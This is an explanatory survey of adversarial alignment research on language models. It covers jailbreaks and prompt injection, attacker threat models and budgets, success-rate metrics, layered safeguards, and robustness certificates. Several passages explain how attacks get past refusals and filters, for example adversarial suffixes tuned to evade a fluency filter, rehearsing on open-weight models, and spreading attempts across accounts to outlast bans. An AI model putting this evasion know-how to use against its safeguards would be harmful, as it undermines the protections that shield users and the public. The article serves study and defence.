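# Adversarial safety alignment of large language models: goals, threat models and evaluation standards

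## What adversarial alignment is and what it aims for

Adversarial alignment is a language model's ability to keep behaving as intended when someone chooses inputs to make it misbehave. The term also refers to research on this ability. "Alignment" can mean any effort to make AI systems act as people want, but in this literature it usually means that the model helps with ordinary requests and declines harmful ones. "Adversarial", a term from computer security, means that an opponent is trying to make the model fail. A model may decline every dangerous request in its developer's test set and still comply when a user disguises such a request or keeps trying.

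### How a model learns to refuse

A developer first trains a language model on a very large body of text, much of it from the internet, to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). The model learns languages, facts, programming and a good deal of harmful material. At this stage it follows instructions poorly and doesn't tend to refuse harmful requests. The developer then trains it on examples of tasks with good responses (instruction tuning). The next step is usually reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's outputs and training makes the outputs they prefer more likely, including refusals of harmful requests.

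Safety training covers far less ground than the general training that precedes it. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) offers two explanations for why refusals fail, and the first, mismatched generalisation, rests on this gap. A request arrives in a form that the model learned to read during general training but that safety training never covered, such as an unusual encoding, so the model understands the request and answers it instead of refusing. The second explanation is competing objectives, in which the attacker words the request so that refusing would conflict with the model's training to follow instructions and continue text plausibly, and that training outweighs the safety training.

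The researchers tested both explanations on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, the leading models of early 2023. They used 32 harmful requests from the developers' own red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and a larger set of 317 requests that both models refused when asked plainly. Both models would therefore have scored perfectly on a simple refusal test using the larger set. Attacks based on the two explanations succeeded on more than 96% of the requests, including all 32 from the developers. Both models are long obsolete, and current ones resist most of the techniques of that period, but the gap between the two measurements is why this field exists. Safety training is densest around plain requests, so attackers look for places where it is thin.

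### The definition

Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, define adversarial alignment as an aligned model's capacity to keep to the objective its developer trained it for "despite input perturbations". A perturbation is a change to the input. They write the general goal of robustness research as a worst case:

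$$\delta^*(x) = \max_{\tilde{x} \in C(x)} d_{out}(f(x), f(\tilde{x}))$$

Here *f* is the model, *x* is an ordinary input, *C(x)* is the set of altered inputs available to the attacker, and *d_out* measures how far the output moves. A robust model keeps δ* small. Every successful attack gives a lower bound on δ*, because it finds one input that moves the output at least that far. An upper bound requires a certificate, which is a proof that covers all of *C(x)*; a failed attack does not provide one.

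The definition measures a model against its developer's intention, not a shared idea of good conduct. This is no problem when a developer tests its own model, but it makes models from different companies harder to compare.

### Who attacks whom

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, distinguish two settings. In one, the jailbreak, the user is the attacker. A mild example is a pupil who poses as a teacher writing an answer key to get the full solution from a tutoring chatbot that its developer trained to give only hints.

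In a prompt injection, the user is the victim of a third party, who plants instructions in material that the model will read on the user's behalf. Suppose someone asks an assistant to summarise the day's email, and one message tells the assistant to end every summary by recommending a certain pizzeria. If the recommendation appears, the injection has worked. A filter for dangerous content would let the summary through, because the recommendation isn't dangerous. The failure is that the model followed the third party's instruction. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre points out in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* that language models do not inherently distinguish instructions from data, so defences have to add that distinction to a technology that lacks it.

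Writers often confuse the two terms. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2024) complained of people who write "prompt injection" when they mean jailbreaking. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), an official survey with advisers from 30 countries, applies "prompt injection" to inputs designed to circumvent safeguards in general. A success rate reported for "prompt injection" may therefore refer to either attack, so it is worth checking which one the testers ran.

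### From image classifiers to chatbots

The field is older than today's chatbots. In 2013 and 2014, Battista Biggio, Christian Szegedy and their co-workers showed that tiny, deliberate changes to an input can make a neural network err. In the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Nicholas Carlini gives the standard example of a classifier that recognises a photograph of a tabby cat with 88% confidence, then labels it guacamole with 99% confidence after a change that people can hardly see. Carlini notes that nobody profits from this particular attack, but the weakness turned out to be general and very hard to remove. By his count, over nine thousand papers in ten years made very limited progress on it.

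In June 2023 Carlini and colleagues asked whether aligned language models share the weakness. They ran the automated text attacks then available against three open models and measured how often each model produced toxic words. This measure is an attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests, or of attempts, on which an attack works. The best attack reached 84% against GPT-2, which had no alignment training, and only 8% against Vicuna, which had some. The researchers doubted that this showed alignment training to be a good defence, so they built test cases in which they knew a successful input existed. The same attacks failed to find those inputs, so the low figure for Vicuna depended as much on the attacks as on the model.

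A month later Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, reported an automated attack that elicited 99 of 100 harmful behaviours from Vicuna. The attack also worked on commercial chatbots whose internals the team could not access, with success rates of up to 84% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 but 2.1% on Claude. The two studies scored different things, so 8% and 99% are not strictly comparable, but the attack had improved in that month. An ASR measures how well one attack works against one model, so it is risky to treat it as a property of the model alone.

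*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*, a workshop paper from the same year, predicted that defences for language models would repeat the history of those for image classifiers, where faulty evaluations kept making weak defences look strong. Zou and colleagues also pointed out that hardly anyone deploys the best image defences, because they are slow, reduce accuracy and stop only a narrow class of attacks.

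Developers of language models now rely on several layers of safeguards, so that an attack that gets past one should meet another. Engineers call this defence in depth. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a statement by the company that makes the Claude models, concedes that full robustness to jailbreaks is probably impossible for any AI model and bases its argument on the combination of safeguards.

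### The kinds of safeguard

Refusal training is the innermost layer. Adversarial training builds on it by having developers collect or construct attacks and train the model to withstand them. This helps, but developers need examples of a failure before they can train against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the result as a game of cat and mouse.

Input and output filters are classifiers, usually smaller AI systems, that run outside the model. They screen the user's request and the model's reply and can block either. Anthropic sets its filters to block some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. Users experience this as over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests.

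Monitors observe the model while it runs. Some read its chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. Others, called probes, read its internal activations, the numbers that pass through the network as it computes.

Account-level measures deal with the person making the requests. OpenAI said in a statement reported by SC Media that it may send suspicious prompts to less capable models or refer the activity for enforcement. It has also banned accounts. According to *Building safeguards for Claude*, Anthropic investigates patterns of violations and can take action against an account.

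Layering safeguards helps only to the extent that they fail on different inputs. If two filters each miss one attack in ten, one in a hundred gets past both when their misses are unrelated, but one in ten still does when they miss the same attacks. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) examines this on about 7,000 exchanges from human red teaming, with every system set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations. A probe and an external filter made more independent errors than two external filters did, which is a good argument for combining different kinds of safeguard.

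### Different goals, different tests

The most prominent reason to work on adversarial alignment is to prevent catastrophic misuse. The *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, tests only two areas: offensive cybersecurity, and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. Models are already highly capable in these areas, and developers have put most of their effort into safeguards against bioweapons and cyberattacks, so weakness here suggests weakness elsewhere, though strength is much less informative. Developers accept large losses in usefulness to prevent such misuse. Anthropic, for example, launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, knowing that this would frustrate legitimate users (*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*).

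Another goal is to protect the users of agents, which are models that act through tools such as a browser or a mailbox. Attackers use prompt injection to get the user's data or to control the agent's tools. Blocking dangerous subjects does little to prevent this, because the injected instruction can be an ordinary request such as "forward this message".

Some researchers study attacks without a particular attacker in mind. Carlini and colleagues compare their work to testing how a self-driving car behaves in the worst conditions, even if nobody would ever try to make it crash. Carlini argues in his talk that if someone trying to make a model misbehave cannot do it, chance will not do it either. This holds only if the attacker is good enough, and the Vicuna result shows how easy it is to misjudge that. A successful attack also does not show that a model will fail by chance, because the bizarre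 input that broke it may never come up by accident. Researchers also use attacks to test how far safety training generalises. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tests whether techniques that a model resists one at a time succeed in combination, as one would expect from mismatched generalisation.

These goals need different tests. Tests for catastrophic misuse should cover the whole deployed system, including its filters, on a few grave subjects and against attackers with realistic resources. They should also consider whether the answers would help an attacker, and treat one reusable attack that unlocks a whole domain of harmful answers as worse than many that each extract a fragment. To test an agent, evaluators give it a legitimate task, plant an instruction in the material it reads, and check what it does and whether it completes the user's task. Researchers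 studying generalisation would rather test the bare model, ideally with full access to its internals, and can use a harmless stand-in for harmful behaviour. Carlini and colleagues, for example, searched the output for words on a list, which suited their question but would be useless for measuring bioweapons risk.

Success on one test is therefore weak evidence of success on another. A filter that blocks every question about biology will improve a misuse score, but it leaves the model's own training as brittle as before and does not address the pizzeria case.

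### What counts as a successful attack

Success is easy to define for attacks on image classifiers. The picture has a correct label, the attacker may change each pixel by a small amount (commonly up to 8/255 of its range), and the attack succeeds if the classifier gives the wrong label. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang et al., 2025) explains that the limit is needed because replacing a picture of a cat with one of a dog would also change the label without being an attack. Jailbreak research has no natural limit on the input, because harmful text is harmful whatever the user typed to get it.

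It is hard to judge whether an attack has succeeded, because a model can reply with any text of any length, and many replies fall between a clear refusal and a clearly harmful answer. Wei and colleagues needed a third label, "unclear", for cases such as a model that explains how to make a bath bomb when the request was for a bomb. They counted any on-topic reply as a success and did not grade its accuracy. Accuracy is difficult to grade because, as Rando and colleagues note, people without expertise cannot easily tell whether dangerous instructions would work. Some replies also count as successes even though the model contributes nothing, as when it repeats harmful text that the user supplied.

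People also disagree about what a model ought to do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a user who asks how to weigh in when their family is divided over euthanasia for a comatose uncle. It also cites a question about weaknesses in national biothreat response, where the same answer could help a student, an official or an attacker.

Developers settle such matters by policy, and their policies differ. Schwinn and colleagues point to benchmarks that count the reproduction of copyrighted text as a security failure, although some developers never trained their models to avoid it. These benchmarks therefore rate such models as less robust because of a design choice. Anthropic publishes the standing instructions it gives Claude, so it does not try to stop users from extracting them. Its policy on software vulnerabilities depends on what other models can do. It aims to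 block Fable 5 from finding flaws that other widely available models cannot find, and regards the rest as low risk. An output that counts as a breach today could therefore count as routine help once other models can find the same flaw.

An ASR depends on all these choices and also on the unit of counting. Bengio and colleagues report that attackers get past safeguards about half the time when they have ten tries. If the tries were independent, a success rate of only 7% on each would produce that figure, so one tester could publish 7% per try and another 50% per ten tries for the same model and attack. The ASR also doesn't measure how much a safeguard reduces the model's usefulness. A model that refuses everything is useless but has an ASR of zero, and only its over-refusal rate would reveal the problem.

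## Who the attacker is assumed to be: access, knowledge and budget

Every test of a safeguard rests on assumptions about the attacker. A threat model states what the attacker wants, what they can access, what they know and what they can spend. A success rate over ten tries, for example, describes a threat only if the attacker gets ten tries. Testers who make different assumptions can examine the same model and reach opposite conclusions.

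The closest thing to a standard vocabulary is the AI 100-2 taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its 2025 edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea et al., 2025), classifies attacks on generative AI by the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge, and by the stage of the system's life at which the attack happens. It lists four goals: disrupting the service for other people, making the system misperform, extracting private information, and bypassing restrictions the owner has placed on its use. A jailbreak serves the last goal, while prompt injection by a third party, which the taxonomy calls "indirect", can serve the other three. The taxonomy also covers attackers who plant material in a model's training data.

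The classification does not include budget, so two attackers with the same goal, access and knowledge fall into the same class even if one has far more time and computing power.

### What the attacker can reach

An ordinary chatbot user can send and read text. When an attempt fails, the model returns a refusal, which reveals little about how close the attempt came. Some programming interfaces also return the probability the model gave to each possible next token. Suppose one wording raises the chance of a compliant opening from one in a million to one in a thousand. The model refuses both times, but the attacker can see the difference and build on the better wording. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, treat black-box access with and without these probabilities as separate settings.

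A developer who builds on a model through its programming interface controls more of the conversation than a chatbot user does. The *AI Security Leaderboard* lists the places where such an attacker can write, including the system prompt (standing instructions that the model gives more weight than the user's), the earlier turns of the conversation, which the attacker can invent, and the results that tools return. Other studies rule much of this out. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues, 2024) assumes an attacker who cannot write the start of the model's reply, remove the system prompt or alter the template that separates the speakers. An attack that needs an invented history therefore falls outside its threat model, although many paying developers could carry it out.

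Some providers sell fine-tuning, which lets customers train the hosted model further on their own examples. Vassilev and colleagues class both this and possession of the weights as "model control". That grouping is coarse, because a provider can inspect a customer's training data and keep its filters around the fine-tuned model, but can do neither once someone has downloaded the weights.

An attacker with the full weights can compute gradients to estimate which changes to an input would do most to produce the desired output. They can also alter the model. Rando and colleagues describe this attacker as strictly more powerful than one who can only change inputs, and point out that the altered model doesn't have to stay good at anything else as long as it outputs the harmful information.

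| Access | What the attacker can do | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | Send prompts and read replies | Anyone with a chat account |
| Output probabilities | See how likely each next token was | Developers, where the interface returns them |
| More of the conversation | Write the system prompt, earlier turns and tool results | Developers who build on the interface |
| Fine-tuning interface | Train the hosted model on chosen examples | Customers of providers that sell this service |
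| Full weights | Compute gradients, read internal states, change the model | Anyone, if the weights are open; otherwise the developer's staff or a thief |

The access levels in the table are only roughly ordered, since an interface may accept an invented conversation history but withhold output probabilities. A prompt injection attacker does not fit in the table at all, because they may have no access to the victim's conversation and control only a web page or an email that the model will read. Vassilev and colleagues call this "resource control". Such an attacker can often still open an account with the same assistant and practise there.

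Attackers can also develop an attack on open models and then use it against closed ones, as Zou and colleagues did with commercial chatbots. Vassilev and colleagues conclude that open-weight models offer a feasible route to attacks on closed ones. A test that allows only text queries may therefore underestimate a real attacker who has text-only access to the target but full access to a similar model.

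### What the attacker knows

An attacker's knowledge is separate from their access. Someone who has read a paper about a filter may know exactly how it works but only be able to send it text.

Papers define "white-box" differently. For Nasr and colleagues, a white-box attacker has the model's parameters, can observe its internal states and can compute gradients. In NIST's terminology, set out by Vassilev and colleagues, a white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data, and an attacker who has the parameters but not the data is "grey-box". Schwinn and colleagues note that outsiders know little about the training data of even open-weight models, so a researcher who downloads one is usually a white-box attacker by Nasr and colleagues' definition but a grey-box attacker by NIST's.

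In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Security engineers generalise this into Kerckhoffs's principle, which is to assume that the attacker knows the design. The opposite approach, security through obscurity, relies on the attacker not knowing the design.

Keeping a defense secret can make it look stronger in an evaluation than it is. Suppose a developer adds a secret filter, and a tester who does not know about it spends a week failing to break the model. The filter may be strong, or the tester may not have known what to attack. In the second case, the protection lasts only until someone works out the design.

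Schwinn and colleagues describe how developers updated some commercial models soon after Zou and colleagues published their attack, and the updated models resisted it. Outsiders could not tell whether the models had become more robust overall or whether the developers had added something that happened to stop that one attack. Several years of research could build on a general improvement in robustness, but very little could build on a fix for a single attack.

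Kerckhoffs's principle limits what developers may count on, but it doesn't oblige them to publish everything. Vassilev and colleagues include limits on public information among the measures that may make attacks harder, and an attacker who has to guess at the defences will waste some effort. Secrecy can be an extra obstacle in a deployed system, but a test that depends on it measures the tester's ignorance along with the strength of the safeguard. The comparison with ciphers also slightly understates the problem for language models, because a stolen key can be replaced with a new one, whereas a developer whose filter leaks may have to train another.

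### Limits on the input

The pixel limit from research on image classifiers has a general form:

$$d_{in}(x, \tilde{x}) \le \epsilon$$

Here *x* is the original picture, *x̃* the altered one, *d_in* a measure of distance such as the largest change to any pixel, and *ε* the limit. The limit was never meant to describe every attack. Rando and colleagues call robustness within it a necessary but not sufficient condition, because a classifier that fails within the limit is certainly fragile, but may still be vulnerable to other attacks even if it passes. The limit was very useful because everyone could use the same one and compare results.

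The limit on how far an attacker can change an image does not carry over to text. Jailbreaks have no natural starting point to measure from, and distance would be hard to define even if they did. Small changes to a picture leave its content alone, but the number of edits to a text doesn't show how much its meaning has changed. Deleting the word "not" can reverse a sentence, and a paraphrase can keep the meaning while changing every word.

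When the field lost its shared limit on what an attacker may change, it also lost a way to check its tests. An attacker who may change everything in an image can replace it with another one, so an attack that fails without limits is faulty. Schwinn and colleagues explain that this check doesn't work for language models, because even attacks without limits could not break them without considerable manual effort. When such an attack fails, the tester cannot tell whether the model is strong or the attack is weak.

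Boreiko and colleagues propose a different restriction, on how unusual the text may be. Some automated attacks add strings of near-gibberish to a request, and a simple statistical filter can spot them. The researchers counted how often each token follows each other token in a very large collection of text, about a trillion tokens. From these counts they estimated *P(w_n | w_{n−1})*, the probability of a token given the one before it. They then moved a window of eight tokens along the attacker's input and computed its perplexity, a measure of how surprising the text is:

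$$PPL = \left( \prod_{n=2}^{8} \frac{1}{P(w_n \mid w_{n-1})} \right)^{1/7}$$

Common word pairs give a low value and rare pairs give a high one. The attacker must keep every window below 38,276, and 99.9% of ordinary text falls below this threshold. This means that a typical step from one token to the next must have a probability of at least about one in 38,000. The researchers also count the computation each attack uses.

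This fluency filter gives attackers and defenders a common rule that does not depend on the model under test, and a provider could install one like it. But it can also reject fluent text that isn't familiar English. When the team translated 300 harmful requests into other languages, with no attack added, the filter rejected 0.3% in English, 29% in German and 69% in Finnish. A stricter threshold stops more attacks but also blocks more legitimate users. Real attackers don't have to write fluently unless the provider runs such a filter.

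### Searching and tailoring

The *AI Security Leaderboard* calls an attack "dynamic" if it searches against the live target, using the result of each attempt to change the next. All other attacks are static, including a prompt that another language model has rewritten without seeing the target's replies, and a conversation of several turns in which the attacker wrote every turn beforehand.

An adaptive attack is one designed or tuned for a particular defence. It can be static, as when someone studies a filter, works out one prompt that it should miss and sends that prompt once. A dynamic attack is not adaptive if the attacker just downloads a standard search program and runs it unchanged against a defended model. Nasr and colleagues complain that evaluations of language-model defences mostly use either old prompts or generic searches with modest computing power, and so never test the defence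 against someone who has thought about it.

Boreiko and colleagues' experiment shows the difference. Their strongest attack combines a handwritten template with a random search for a suffix. When the search ignored the filter, the attack reached an average success rate of 89% on ten open models, but the filter then caught nearly all of the resulting prompts. When the team limited the search to suffixes that would pass the filter, the average success rate was 82% with the filter in place. Both versions searched against the model, but only the second took account of the defence, so testing with the first alone would have made the filter look nearly perfect.

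A dynamic attack requires access to the system, while an adaptive attack requires knowledge of its defences. Vassilev and colleagues therefore treat adaptive attacks under white-box knowledge, where the attacker knows the mitigations. The distinction isn't perfectly sharp, because a long enough search against the whole system, including its filters, can find an input tailored to the defence without anyone understanding why it works.

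### Units of budget

Queries are the easiest part of an attacker's budget to count, and a provider can observe them unless the attacker runs their own copy of the model. According to Nasr and colleagues, the attack by Zou and colleagues takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to find a 20-token suffix. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) points out that two attacks with equal numbers of responses may still need very different amounts of computation if one uses helper models, gradients or longer replies.

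Boreiko and colleagues count computation in floating-point operations, so the figure does not depend on the hardware. This suits comparisons between search programs, but it captures almost none of the human ingenuity behind an attack. Their count leaves out, for example, the work of writing the template for their strongest attack.

FAR.AI reports dollars. Its *AI Security Leaderboard* estimates what an attacker with its toolkit would spend to find one universal jailbreak, which it defines as an attack that works on at least 75% of the harmful requests in a domain. The estimate is roughly a product:

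$$\text{cost} \approx \text{price per attempt} \times \text{candidates tried} \times \text{attempts per candidate}$$

The imagined attacker tests each candidate on eight requests and drops it if it fails on more than half. The remaining candidates are tested on about a hundred more, because the researchers calculated that 103 requests were needed to distinguish, with reasonable confidence, a candidate that works 85% of the time from one that works 75% of the time. They also correct for near-duplicates, because an attacker searching at random will take longer to find one of ten successful attacks if all ten are small variations on a single idea than if they are widely different.

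Dollar figures are easy to over-interpret because they depend on the developer's prices and the attacker's method. The price per attempt comes from the developer's price list, so a developer could double a model's apparent robustness by doubling its price. An attacker who skips the first screen and tests every candidate in full would pay about five to eleven times as much to break the same models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, cautions that the figures measure how hard an attack is to find and are not a market price. They are better for ranking models, whose measured costs differ more than a hundredfold, than for predicting what a criminal would spend.

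Hours are a suitable measure for human attackers, who may send few queries and think for a long time between them. But how much an attacker achieves in an hour depends on expertise. In FAR.AI's tests, combinations chosen by an experienced red-teamer produced roughly ten times as many universal jailbreaks against the weaker models as combinations chosen at random. Expertise is thus closer to a multiplier on the other units than a separate unit, and a report of "40 hours of testing" is hard to interpret without knowing how experienced the testers were.

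### Unlimited or bounded

Nasr and colleagues deliberately give the attacker a large amount of computing power because they want to know whether a defence works at all, rather than how hard it is to break. If a test stops early, a defence can pass merely by making attacks slow. They accept that slowness can provide real security, as in cryptography, where breaking a good cipher would take more computation than anyone can assemble. A defence that a cluster of graphics processors can break in 24 hours does not provide that kind of security.

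Boreiko and colleagues measured how a small computing budget can mislead testers. They compared their word-pair filter with one that uses the language model itself to judge how surprising a text is. Attacks tuned to each filter succeeded on 62% of the requests in both cases, but the median attack on the model-based filter took about four and a half times as much computation. A tester whose budget fell between the two medians would have rated the model-based filter as much more robust. The researchers argue that this filter gives a false sense of robustness.

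One argument for assuming a bounded budget is that real attackers have limited skill and will only put in so much effort. Vassilev and colleagues observe that testing can close off enough routes to push an attack above "would-be attackers' threshold of effort or capability", even if theory rules out perfect protection. If breaking a safeguard takes more effort or money than getting the same information elsewhere, the safeguard deters anyone who weighs the two. Assuming an unlimited attacker doesn't help a developer choose between two imperfect safeguards, because that attacker would break both.

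These positions conflict less than they appear to, because they concern different claims. Someone who announces a new defence is claiming that it removes a weakness, so testers should give the attacker the largest budget they can afford. Someone deciding whether to release a model needs to know what an attack would cost the people likely to try it. A result from a test with a bounded budget goes out of date sooner, because it depends on the price of computing and the tools attackers share. It is also easier to abuse, because the developer can choose the bound. A bounded test is persuasive only if the testers justify the budget by describing a real attacker and report how the success rate changed as spending approached the limit, since a rate that was still rising reflects the budget more than the model.

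### What repeated attempts add up to

The simplest model of a budget treats every attempt as an independent draw. If each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is

$$P = 1 - (1-p)^K$$

If a model resists 999 attempts in 1,000, a single attempt succeeds with probability *p* = 0.1%. The chance of at least one success rises to 9.5% over 100 attempts and to more than 99.9% over 10,000. An attacker who has the budget for 10,000 attempts will therefore almost certainly get through, even though the model is no weaker on the last attempt than on the first.

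Real attempts are not independent draws with one fixed probability, mainly because some requests are harder to get answered than others. Suppose that *p* is 0.2% for half of the harmful requests and zero for the rest, so the average is still 0.1%. After 100 attempts on each request, the attacker has broken about 9% of them, almost exactly what the formula predicts. After 10,000 attempts on each, the attacker has broken half of them and will never break the others. A test with 100 attempts per request could hardly distinguish this case from one where *p* is 0.1% for every request, but in that case 10,000 attempts on each would break nearly all of them.

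*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) examines how repeated attempts change an attacker's chance of success, using data that include frontier models' responses to 159 harmful requests. For any single request, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially as attempts increase. Averaged over many requests, it can shrink far more slowly, as a power of the number of attempts, because a few requests that rarely succeed come to dominate the average. This slower decline depends on how many such requests there are, and one of the models studied did not show it.

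Risk also depends on whether the attacker would accept any harmful answer or needs a particular one. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) distinguishes an attacker who draws a new harmful request for every attempt from one who keeps trying the same request. A vandal who wants an embarrassing screenshot resembles the first, and someone stuck on one step of making a weapon resembles the second. In the example above, the first attacker has a 0.1% chance of success on each attempt and is nearly certain to get some harmful answer within 10,000 attempts. The second has a 50% chance of having picked a request that never succeeds.

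*Escaping Alignment* (2026) reports that success rates over repeated attempts do not follow a clean power law, and that the probability of success varies between rewordings of a single request as well as between requests. Extrapolating from small tests is therefore risky, because a curve that fits the first hundred attempts may be wrong about the next thousand.

Attempts also affect one another. In a dynamic attack, each failure helps the attacker choose the next attempt, so *p* rises as the attack proceeds. But if the model always gives the same reply to the same prompt, sending that prompt 10,000 times is no more likely to succeed than sending it once.

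The provider can respond too. Let each attempt succeed with probability 0.1%, and let each failure carry a 1% chance that the provider closes the account. An attacker with one account now has about a 9% chance of ever succeeding, however patient they are:

$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)b} = \frac{0.001}{0.001 + 0.999 \times 0.01} \approx 0.09$$

where *b* is the chance of a ban after a failure. On average the attacker will need about eleven accounts. They will still make about 1,000 attempts in all, the same as without bans, so the ban has changed what the attacker runs out of. Eleven accounts are a small inconvenience if an email address is enough to open one, and a serious obstacle if each requires a verified identity. Vassilev and colleagues suggest both identity checks and limits on the number of queries, and warn that restrictions on use can get in the way of legitimate work.

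Bans work only where the provider can observe the attempts. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes attackers who move from one company's model to another's, trying to find a weak one before their activity alerts security staff. A company that counts failed attempts on its own service sees only part of that activity. An attacker who rehearses on a downloaded model gives providers nothing to observe until the attack is ready, and may then need only a few queries to the real target.

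## What theory can prove about robustness

Theorists mostly ignore the attacker's budget and ask whether a working attack exists. They study the worst case δ*, the largest change in the model's output that an attacker can cause by altering an input *x*, such as a plainly worded harmful request. The set *C(x)* contains every altered input *x̃* that the threat model allows, for example *x* followed by any suffix of up to 20 tokens. In the simplest version for jailbreaks, the change *d_out* is 1 if the model refuses *x* but answers *x̃*, and 0 otherwise. Then δ* is 1 if any allowed suffix works and 0 if none does.

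### Bounds from below and above

Schwinn and colleagues note that computing δ* exactly is NP-hard in most practical settings, so no known method stays fast as the problem grows. Trying every input is hopeless too. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10^90 suffixes of 20 tokens. Researchers therefore try to trap δ* between two numbers they can compute:

$$\delta_{attack}(x) \le \delta^*(x) \le \delta_{certificate}(x)$$

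Attacks give a lower bound on δ*, and certificates give an upper bound. A successful jailbreak raises the lower bound to 1, so δ* must be 1. If an attack fails and there is no certificate, δ* could still be anywhere between 0 and 1, so the test hasn't narrowed the range.

*Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (2026) expresses this asymmetry in logic by classifying "this system is safe" as a Π₁ statement, a claim about every input and every number of steps. One finite counterexample can refute that claim and so prove the Σ₁ statement "this system is unsafe", but no number of failed attacks can prove the system safe.

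The gap between the upper and lower bounds on robustness can be wide. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, built a strong white-box attack and ran it on 50 harmful requests. Every deterministic defence they tested fell to 2% robustness or less, while defences that randomly mask or replace parts of the input kept 62% to 88%. The researchers did not believe the higher figures, because a 20-token suffix is long enough to change what a request means. They concluded that the randomness was hindering the attack's search. Yet their certificate for one such defence, wrapped around a safety detector, covers an average of only 6.41 changed tokens in a suffix. For much longer suffixes, neither the attack nor the certificate establishes whether the defence holds.

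### Erase-and-check

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) offers a certificate based on a procedure called erase-and-check. The procedure uses an ordinary safety filter that labels a prompt harmful or safe. It runs the filter on the whole prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, then without its last two, and so on until it has erased *d* tokens. If the filter flags any of these versions, the procedure rejects the prompt.

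Suppose a harmful request is 12 tokens long, the attacker appends 6 tokens of gibberish, and *d* is 10. The filter checks the 18-token input and ten shortened versions, 11 checks in all. The version with six tokens erased is the original request, letter for letter. If the filter recognises that request in its plain form, the procedure rejects the input, whatever the six tokens were and however the attacker found them. In general, for a request *P* and any suffix *α* of at most *d* tokens:

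$$\Pr[\text{erase-and-check flags } P + \alpha] \ge \Pr[\text{filter flags } P]$$

The theorem is that inequality, and the example contains its proof. It lets researchers compute the guarantee without running an attack. To get the certified detection rates, Kumar and colleagues measured how often their filters caught plain harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard collection. A filter made from the language model Llama 2 caught 92% of 520 requests, and a small classifier trained for the task caught all 120 in its test set. Without the erasing step, an automated attack cut the small classifier's detection rate to zero by adding only 12 tokens. The erasing step provably prevents such a complete failure for this kind of attack.

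Increasing *d* does not lower the certified figure, but it makes false alarms more likely to block harmless prompts, because each prompt must pass *d* + 1 checks and failing one is enough to block it. If each check independently had a 1% chance of wrongly flagging a harmless text, then *d* = 20 would block 19% of harmless prompts. The actual losses were only 2% to 3%, partly because the researchers had trained the small classifier on shortened harmless prompts.

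Computation is a worse problem once the attacker may put tokens somewhere other than the end:

| Where the attacker may add tokens | Versions to check | Number for a 30-token input, *d* = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| At the end | *d* + 1 | 7 |
| In one block anywhere | about *n* × *d*, for *n* tokens | 166 |
| At any positions | every way of erasing up to *d* tokens | 768,212 |

For the last of these, the average time per prompt rose from 0.01 to 28 seconds as the researchers increased *d* from 0 to 6, even with the small classifier and short prompts.

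The guarantee depends entirely on the filter to recognize harm. If the filter misses a request in its plain form, as the Llama 2 version did 8% of the time, erasing tokens gives no assurance of catching it. The guarantee also holds only if the attacker adds text and leaves the plain request intact. It doesn't apply when an attacker rewords the request, translates it or spreads it over several messages. Kumar and colleagues leave changes to the request itself to future work.

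### Smoothing, and the certificates since

Most other certificates use randomised smoothing, which came from image classification. The defender makes many randomly altered copies of an input, runs the system on each and uses the average or majority result. SmoothLLM alters the characters in each copy. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) explains that this exploits the fragility of machine-generated suffixes, since changing 10% of a suffix's characters could bring the attack success rate below 1%.

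Random masking shows why such certificates tend to be small. Suppose the defender hides each token with probability *m*, and let *g(x)* be the share of masked copies that a detector flags as harmful. If the attacker changes *k* tokens, there is a probability *m^k* that the masks hide all of them, in which case the detector sees exactly what it would have seen without the attack. Chen and colleagues derive the guarantee

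$$g(\tilde{x}) \ge g(x) - (1 - m^k)$$

Suppose a detector flags 99% of the masked copies of a harmful request and must keep flagging more than half. If the masks hide half the tokens, the formula cannot certify the detector against even one changed token, because the guaranteed share falls to 0.99 − 0.5 = 0.49. If they hide 90% of the tokens, the formula certifies it against six changes. But the AdvBench requests average about 16 tokens, and few detectors could recognise a request from the one or two tokens left. Using random replacement instead of masking, Chen and colleagues certified a GPT-4o-based detector against an average of 2.02 changed tokens. They also proved that no method can guarantee more from the value of *g(x)* alone, so larger certificates will need extra knowledge about the detector.

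Unlike erase-and-check, smoothing can cover changes inside the request, but it is weaker against suffixes. Kumar and colleagues showed that a majority vote over the erased versions can certify a suffix of at most *d*/2 tokens, because most versions must trigger the filter, whereas erase-and-check needs only one.

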